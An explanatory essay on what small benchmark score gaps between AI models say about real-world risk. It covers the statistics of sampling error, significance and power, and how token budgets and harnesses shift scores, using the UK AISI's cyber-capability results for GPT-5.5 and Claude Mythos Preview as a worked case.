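# What small benchmark gaps between AI models say about real-world risk

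## What a benchmark gap is and what risk it is meant to indicate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to artificial intelligence (AI) models to compare their performance. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code and can then answer questions, write programs or operate software. The score gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two models' scores on the same benchmark. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every major release, and the new model often leads its predecessor or a rival by only a few points.

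Most benchmarks test useful skills such as programming or mathematics, but some test skills that could help a person do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous viruses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on tests of harmful capabilities to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. People can therefore use a gap of two or three points to argue that one model is more dangerous than another, or that it is no more dangerous and can be released under the same rules. Either argument depends on several steps that the scores do not establish.

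### How answers become one score

Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union set out the usual vocabulary in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A test item is a single question or problem, and a trial is a single attempt at it. A multiple-choice question about virology can be graded with an answer key, but a written laboratory plan needs an expert or another AI model to grade it against a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each mark. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a common cybersecurity exercise, the model earns the point only if it breaks into a practice computer and retrieves a hidden piece of text.

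The results then usually go into a plain average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items and each s is the result on one item, which is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or the share of successful trials if the model tried the item several times. If a benchmark has 200 items, and model A solves 124 while model B solves 130, their scores are 62% and 65%. The gap of three percentage points comes from a net difference of six items.

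The same gap in percentage points can be a small or large relative change, depending on the scores. Model B, at 65%, solved 4.8% more items than model A, at 62%, and failed on 7.9% fewer. The relative changes can be much larger near the ends of the scale. A rise from 2% to 5% is also three points, but it means two and a half times as many successes, and a rise from 96% to 99% removes three quarters of the failures. A company could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Readers can't tell from any of them whether 65% is a strong result, which is one reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to consider a human baseline.

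*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes tests realistic enough to show what a model could do in the world from tests that only compare it with another model or with people. Its example of the second kind is a comparison of two models on capture-the-flag challenges. The result may indicate that one model is likely to be much more useful than the other for exploiting software flaws, but testers need other evidence about at least one model to learn how dangerous either is.

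### Capability, safeguards and risk

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing a program that exploits it. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves the word "dangerous" for a capability that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno pictures the pathway as a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs. A state laboratory has staff, money and materials, so expert advice from a model may be the rung it lacks, while a novice with no materials would still be far from the top with the same advice. When there is a gap between two models, the better one may therefore be more dangerous only when certain actors use it.

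Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already have. If 5 of every 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and 15 of every 100 can do it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, which is 3 here. If nobody could do the task without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

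Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about making a pathogen more contagious. They can change what users get out of a model without changing its underlying capability.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a safety policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Developers specify such capabilities beforehand and then test whether a model has them, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the policies that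 its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys, developers whose model crosses a threshold then assess whether their safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to release it.

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses. If a model gives criminals competent help with malicious software, that help counts towards its absolute risk even if they could get it elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other resources already make possible. The same model may therefore pose almost no marginal risk if anyone can download an equally helpful one.

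The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's policy is to compare a model with currently available tools, including models anyone can download. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A model that looks harmless compared with current tools can therefore look risky compared with the 2023 baseline.

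### Expected harm

Safety engineers define risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes this definition from an international product-safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who also required a scenario: a description of what could happen. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as a single quantity, the expected magnitude of harm. For deliberate misuse it helps to split the likelihood into how often people try and how often they succeed:

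expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

or, in symbols, E = N × p × H.

In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of one type in a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. Expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $100 million a year. A model that raised the success rate to 1.1% would add $10 million, as would a 10% rise in attempts with no change in skill. If several groups of attackers matter, one calculates expected harm for each group and adds the results, because a model may help novices a great deal and experts not at all.

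At most, a benchmark helps estimate the middle term, p. A test of virology or hacking doesn't measure how many people want to cause harm, or how many would die if they succeeded, though the model may well affect both numbers. NIST says that models can increase the number of people able to take part in malicious activity. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a quantitative risk model of attacks by lone individuals, Righetti (2025) assumes that the share of science graduates who attempt an attack would double if AI could coach them through the laboratory work and the planning. That estimate rests on judgement about people and their motives, which test scores don't measure.

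A benchmark score is only indirectly connected with p, because it records how often a model gets an item right, whereas p is how often a real attacker who uses the model completes an attack. NIST gives several reasons why the two can differ. Harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Many attacks need physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Attackers may already have better tools, and controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a model can do. If most attempts fail because the materials are hard to get, better answers about biology may not change p. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes capabilities as only the source of risk, and *CENTRY* treats risk as dependent on deployment conditions, so that a model has no single risk figure of its own.

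### The chain from score to release

Getting from a score gap to a decision about a model takes five inferences:

score → true capability → completed task → help to a person → expected harm → release decision

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that benchmark scores often depend on chains of proxies that people assume are valid without justifying the assumption. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies measurement theory to a well-known safety benchmark. In that theory, a score supports a claim about a model only with a warrant, meaning grounds for thinking that the quality in question exists and that it drives the model's answers. Each step in the chain needs its own warrant, and at each step the gap between models can shrink, grow or reverse.

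True capability is what a model could do across all tasks of the kind the benchmark samples, given suitable prompts and tools. A gap that comes from a lucky choice of items shrinks on a fresh set. It can also reverse. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a review of tests of models that act through software tools, reports that trivial changes in the set-up can flip a result. A gap can also understate the real difference. On a saturated benchmark, where the leading models score near the maximum, two models one point apart may differ widely on harder problems. Repeating the test does not solve this problem, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability in question. The survey asks researchers to state what a score means, whom or what it covers, how they ran the test and which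 decision it will serve before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability.

A whole task consists of many steps, so a slight advantage on each step compounds into a larger gap in how often the models complete the task. If neither model can do a required step, both fail and the gap disappears. The model with the higher average score may also be worse at the step that decides whether the task succeeds, and then the other model completes the task more often.

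The effect of a benchmark gap also depends on the person using the model. People may misread good advice or lack the skill to carry it out, so a higher-scoring model may help them no more than a lower-scoring one, and may help them less if its explanations are less clear. But if someone lacks only one piece of knowledge, a small difference between models can determine whether they succeed. In one study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. The two studies are not directly comparable, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models had no effect, but the results are good grounds for not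 inferring laboratory success from a written answer.

Expected harm depends not only on how much a model helps but also on the other terms of the identity and on safeguards. Wide availability can multiply a small uplift across many attempts. Strong safeguards can make a more capable model less risky in practice than a less capable one. If defenders block the attack at some other point, the gap hardly matters.

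The decision to release a model depends on benefits and rules as well as risk. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified, so a model with somewhat higher expected harm may still be the better one to release. When a rule sets a threshold, two nearly equal models on either side of it get different treatment. Developers also use relative capability assessments, in which they argue that a new model is acceptably safe because it is no more capable than one they have already judged acceptably safe.

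### Two opposite errors

Readers can mistake noise in a small gap for danger. Model B in the example above answered six more of the 200 items correctly, but it might have scored lower than the other model on a different 200. NIST warns that cheap early benchmarks may indicate a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm. Restricting access because of a false alarm may shut out defenders who need the same capabilities to find and repair software flaws.

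The opposite error is to dismiss a small gap that carries a model past a threshold. Suppose novices fail at a laboratory procedure because of one troubleshooting problem, which the older model never solves and the newer one always does. If two of the benchmark's 200 items test that problem, the improvement raises the average score by only one percentage point.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking such a model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want uplift trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The argument is convincing for catastrophic harms, which nobody can undo, but less so for petty fraud. It also doesn't justify restricting every model that scores a point higher than the last, because people choose policy thresholds and the danger may rise smoothly across them. The laboratory example differs because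 it contains a hidden jump, which testers would find by looking at the two items or by watching novices attempt the procedure.

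## Sampling error: whether the gap is real

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its builders could have written, and a language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Scores therefore vary by chance. Sampling error is the difference between the score a model got and its true score, which is the average it would get over every question of that kind under the same test conditions. Other sciences have long had formulas for estimating this error, but AI developers seldom used them until *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explained how to apply them to language models.

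Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 415 of the same questions correctly (83%). Luck can easily produce a lead of 15 questions.

### The standard error of one score

Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a huge imaginary pool. If a model would answer a share p of the pool correctly, its result on one drawn question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result, its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

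SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, for model A and 1.7 points for model B. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% interval is therefore 80% ± 3.5 points for A and 83% ± 3.3 points for B. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

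Test builders choose questions by hand, so the assumption that the questions were drawn at random is convenient but false. The interval accounts for the luck of getting these 500 questions instead of 500 similar ones, but not for a benchmark that is easier or narrower than the work it is meant to represent.

### The difference between two scores

Comparing the two intervals by eye is misleading, because the models are unlikely to be very lucky and very unlucky at the same time. The gap needs a standard error of its own. If the models answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

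SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.79² + 1.68²) = 2.45 points

The 95% interval for the gap is then 3 ± 4.8 points, from a 1.8-point lead for A to a 7.8-point lead for B.

Developers usually give both models the same questions. A hard set pulls both scores down together, so some of the luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison takes this into account:

SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

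Here r is the correlation between the two models' results. It is 0 if one model's success on a question doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.74 points and the 95% interval narrows to 3 ± 3.4. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero, and this one still narrowly includes it.

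Counting questions leads to the same conclusion. With a correlation of about 0.5, both models solve about 370 questions and both miss about 55. Model A alone solves 30, and model B alone solves 45. Only these last 75 questions help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 75 would be like a coin toss, and 75 tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 30 about one time in ten. This calculation is called the sign test. Nobody can run it from two published scores alone, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences and correlations too.

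### How small a gap a test can find

A test can also miss a real gap. Its power is the chance that it will find a difference of a given size if there is one. To count as significant, an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of results to land beyond that line, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually find, is therefore

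minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE(B − A)

if "usually" means 80% of the time, the common choice. With 500 questions it is 2.8 × 1.74, or 4.9 points. If model B's true lead is three points, the test has only about a 41% chance of finding it.

Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed to find a difference d:

n = 2.8² × v / d²

where v is the variance of the difference on a single question, about 0.15 in this example. A three-point gap takes about 1,300 questions with pairing and 2,600 without. A one-point gap takes nearly 12,000, because the number grows with the square of the precision required.

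Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where detecting a three-point gap takes about 969. The example contains an arithmetic error. If two scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so about 727 questions are needed. The advice is still sensible, because the example also assumes no randomness in a model's answers to a given question, and any randomness would raise the number needed.

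### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks include several questions about one text, or many versions of one problem. A model that misreads the text may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If each group has m questions and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the results within a group are, the variance of the score is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with unrelated questions.

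Suppose the 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, and ρ for the difference between the two models is 0.25. The variance then doubles and the interval widens from ±3.4 points to ±4.8, which cancels the gain from pairing. The effect varies widely between real benchmarks. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

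Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect by drawing many sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a large collection. When each problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was just as narrow in the second case, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was smaller for software tasks. Taking 40 tasks from two programming projects, instead of choosing them at random from twelve, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

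A benchmark with few sources can't reveal this problem by itself, because there are too few sources to compare. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot run or the published results of other models, and widening the interval accordingly. In the mathematics experiment, with ρ taken from a pilot on 15 other questions, the widened interval contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. In the software experiment, with ρ taken from the results of ten other AI systems, it did so 94% to 95% of the time. The method should interest people who test for dangerous capabilities, because fifty hacking challenges built around the same few types of software flaw are much less informative than fifty unrelated ones.

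### Repeated attempts and Wang's three kinds of noise

Testers who can't write more questions can ask each one several times. If a model makes K attempts at each of n questions, and the score is the average, its variance is

(variance between questions + variance between attempts / K) / n

Asking a model each question several times reduces only the variation between its attempts at the same question. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never solves to questions it always solves. A second attempt at each question cuts the total variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering a model's "temperature" setting makes its answers less random, but Miller advises against using it to reduce variance. Doing so changes the model under test and may turn variation between attempts into variation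 between questions, which repetition can't remove.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, named and measured these components. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and total noise is the two combined. A common mistake is to run one benchmark five times and treat the spread of the scores as total noise, when it measures only prediction noise. The spread would be zero for a model that always gave the same answers, even if a different set of questions would have changed its rank.

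Wang, a researcher at Meta, collected question-level results for many models and benchmarks and calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models with similar scores, more than 100,000 pairs in all. Total noise turned out to be highly predictable. On most benchmarks the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

SE(B − A) ≈ SE(A)

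In the running example, the rule gives 1.8 points, compared with 1.74 from the full calculation. The rule amounts to assuming a correlation of about 0.5, so a reader with only the scores and the number of questions can reasonably guess whether a gap is significant.

Wang also found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, which makes repeated attempts at each problem especially useful. For a model that scores about 50% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with many attempts per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

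The rule of thumb fails on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing. It also doesn't account for grouped questions, so real errors may be larger than it suggests. Repeating the test enough times can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, two models have true success rates of 60% and 61% on every question, and with enough attempts a tester can be almost certain that the second is better, even though the difference is only one point.

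### Tests with only tens of items

The formulas above rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models with known success rates on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

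The usual formula fails most clearly when a score is at or near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 10), which is zero, as if ten failures proved that the model could never succeed. A Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate p that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the score. For ten failures, the interval runs from 0% to 28%, so a model that would succeed one time in five could still fail all ten.

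Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every true rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. The older, exact Clopper–Pearson interval is safe but wider than necessary. For comparing two models, they examine Fisher's exact test, which is also conservative, and Bayesian estimates of the gap. When questions came in groups or both models answered the same small set, only the Bayesian methods gave intervals that contained the true value close to as often as their stated level.

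These experiments favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the simulated success rates came from the same even distribution that the methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that coverage generally stayed at least as good as with the usual formula. No sharp line separates small tests from large ones. Wang accepts the bell curve above about 100 questions, where the shortfall of 2.5 percentage points that Bowyer and colleagues found is a minor problem compared with grouped questions. The shortfall is a serious problem when a test has only ten or twenty results.

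### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Tests of dangerous capabilities often include few tasks, since experts must write them and a single run may take hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, faced this problem in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On its hardest capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

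The margin of error was very wide. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 gives AISI's pre-release results as 66.7% ± 15.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% ± 19.2 points for GPT-5.4. All these percentages are consistent with 21 expert tasks run five times each, or 105 runs per model. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 runs and Mythos Preview in 72. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a test of this size can detect only gaps of about 23 points or more, and detecting a three-point gap would take about 1,200 expert tasks.

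Mythos Preview had scored 73% on the expert tasks in AISI's slightly earlier *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The reason for the drop to 68.6% is unclear, though new runs or changes in grading might account for it. AISI later received a newer version of the model but didn't use it for either figure, so it can't explain the drop. The difference is about five runs in 105, which is well within the error bars and larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

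AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Published counts of completed runs differ. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had finished 3 of 10 runs. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives 1 of 10 before the model's release, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 of 10 by early May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the most recent figures, 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

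One model succeeded twice as often as the other, in 6 of 10 runs against 3 of 10, but this is weak evidence that it is better. If the models were equally good, their 9 successes in 20 runs would still split at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Against a rival with 3 successes in 10, a model would need 9 in 10 to reach significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 30%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each model, or somewhat more with Fisher's test, which is conservative.

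Even 40 runs would reduce only the prediction noise, because they would all take place on the same simulated network and the result might be different on another. Ten runs on each of four networks would give a better estimate of hacking ability in general, though a less precise one for any single network.

Larger gaps can be unreliable too. OpenAI ran its own set of 15 attack scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 93% of them and GPT-5.4 passed 73%. The 20-point gap comes from three scenarios that only GPT-5.5 passed. If each model had been equally likely to be the only one to pass each of those three, the same model would have passed all three one time in four. GPT-5.4 scored nearly seven points below the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex because of a single scenario.

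Small samples are less of a problem when the question is whether a model can do something at all. No model had finished "The Last Ones" before Mythos Preview. Its initial 3 successes in 10 attempts would not be significantly better than 0 in 10 (p ≈ 0.21), but one success was enough to prove that it could carry out the attack. Wang makes a similar point about open mathematical problems, where nobody would object to a sample of one. But Wang adds that once models have some successes, comparisons between them must meet the ordinary standard.

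AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that reflects this asymmetry. It repeats tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops when an estimate is precise or stable. In trials on public benchmarks, this cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires more data before stopping, because one rare success may be what the testers were looking for.

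### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A p-value of 0.37 measures how well the results fit the assumption that the two models are equal, not the probability that they are. With ten runs per model, the results also fit many other assumptions. An interval suited to small samples puts the difference in success rates on "The Last Ones" between 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour and 60 in Mythos Preview's. Under the even starting assumption that Bowyer and colleagues use, there is about a 90% chance that Mythos Preview has the higher true success rate.

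The newer Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model managed 0 of 10, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). An exact test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. That still misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but it would be strange to treat it as evidence that the models are equally capable.

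Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the models had looked so similar because some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview and many of the benchmarks were close to saturated. For example, AISI found that on the six longest of its isolated hacking challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded every time and GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six, which leaves almost no room for a difference to appear. Newer and harder tests in which models had to write working exploits showed a large gap.

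Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't settle whether the gap between the models is real. Judging by the harder tests, the two probably do differ in exploit writing.

The evidence a company needs therefore depends on what it claims. To advertise a model as better, it needs an interval that excludes zero, but to say the model is no more dangerous than an older one, it needs an interval that excludes any worrying increase, which is what a non-inferiority test checks. A statistically insignificant gap is not enough to show this, because a company could get one by testing on very few tasks, even if the new model were more dangerous.

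### How many benchmarks produce false gaps

Developers rarely publish only one score. If two models are equally good and a developer compares them on ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty benchmarks it is 64%. The chance of a false finding also rises when somebody divides a benchmark into topics and reports the topic with the largest gap.

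Selecting only significant results also exaggerates real differences. In the 500-question example, an observed gap is significant only if it exceeds 3.4 points. If model B's true lead is three points, every significant result in its favour overstates that lead.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so that with ten benchmarks each gap must be significant at 0.5%. This makes real gaps harder to detect, and the minimum detectable difference in the example rises from 4.9 points to 6.3. That is a poor trade-off for safety testing, where missing an increase in capability may be worse than a false alarm. It may be better to combine the evidence across benchmarks. Wang suggests dividing each gap by its standard error to get a z-score, adding up the z-scores and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If model B had the same inconclusive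 lead on three independent benchmarks, with a z-score of 1.73 on each, the combined z-score would be 3.0, well above the 1.96 needed for significance.

The method also casts doubt on an example of Miller's, which compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions, but trails by 3.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. Only the first gap is significant, since the others have much larger standard errors, and Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon. But this treats two uncertain losses as ties. The three z-scores are 3.6, −1.5 and −1.6, and combining them with equal weight gives 0.3, which favours neither model. Weighting every question equally instead gives 1.8, because the largest benchmark then dominates. An analyst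 who chose the weights after seeing the scores could therefore report either a near tie or a near-significant win for Galleon.

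## Elicitation: how test conditions move scores

More questions make a benchmark score more precise, but they don't correct for the test conditions. These include the prompt, the amount of computing allowed, the settings that determine what the model refuses to do, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the work of choosing these conditions, and sometimes training the model further, to bring out its best performance. If poor conditions lower a model's score by ten points on 500 questions, they will lower it by about ten points on 50,000, and the larger test will only put a narrower confidence interval around a score that is too low.

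The error carries over into the gap between two models unless the conditions hold both back equally:

measured gap = gap at best performance − (B's shortfall − A's shortfall)

If model B's real lead over model A is three points, but the test conditions lower B's score by eight points and A's by only two, A appears to lead by three.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving trained models, such as better prompts, tools and methods of choosing among several answers. They estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty times.

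### Token budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that capability is a curve of scores against this cap, not a single score. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

For "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens spent, up to 100 million per run. No model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported in April 2026 that, with the full budget, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, reached step 7 with marginally fewer tokens than any other model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight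 Models on Cyber?*, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A test with a small budget would have given GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 about the same score.

Shorter hacking tasks also take large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings, which is larger than many published gaps between models.

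The effect is much smaller on some benchmarks. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. A tenfold increase added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, although the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling the usual limit added only 0.3 points, but that limit was already about 16 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, also rose by only 0.3 points, with a limit about 600 times the usual one. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running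 code.

Newer models usually gain more from a large token budget, so a low cap can hide part of their lead. AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster.

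A model that trails at a small token budget can lead at a larger one if its score rises faster with added tokens. Suppose model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains two points with every doubling, while model B scores 34% with the same budget and gains four. The two tie at 8 million tokens, and B leads at larger budgets.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 34% | A leads by 6 points |
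| 8 million | 46% | 46% | Tie |
| 64 million | 52% | 58% | B leads by 6 points |

With 10,000 questions and a budget of 1 million tokens, A's lead would be statistically significant, at about twelve standard errors. A would still be the weaker model for anyone who can use 64 million tokens.

### Harnesses and tools

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models of similar strength on 100 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness gave a model no help when something went wrong. The improved one shortened the record of earlier work and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also made the model check its work and go back after a mistake. The success rates were:

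| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model scored highest in one harness. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The changes in ranking are weak evidence because, with 100 tasks and two runs of each, the standard error of a gap between two models is roughly four points, so their order could easily change by chance. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but four or five would be expected by chance if the three models were equally good. The rise in scores from the minimal to the full harness is more convincing because all three models improved.

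In public results on SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, according to Zhang and colleagues, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's own. A company that ran its own model in a specialised harness and its rivals' models in the standard one could therefore report a lead that came entirely from the harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* puts the effect of switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified at up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

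Some effects are much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard results on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, where scores with a coding harness and a general-purpose one differed by 34 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and by nearly 48 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

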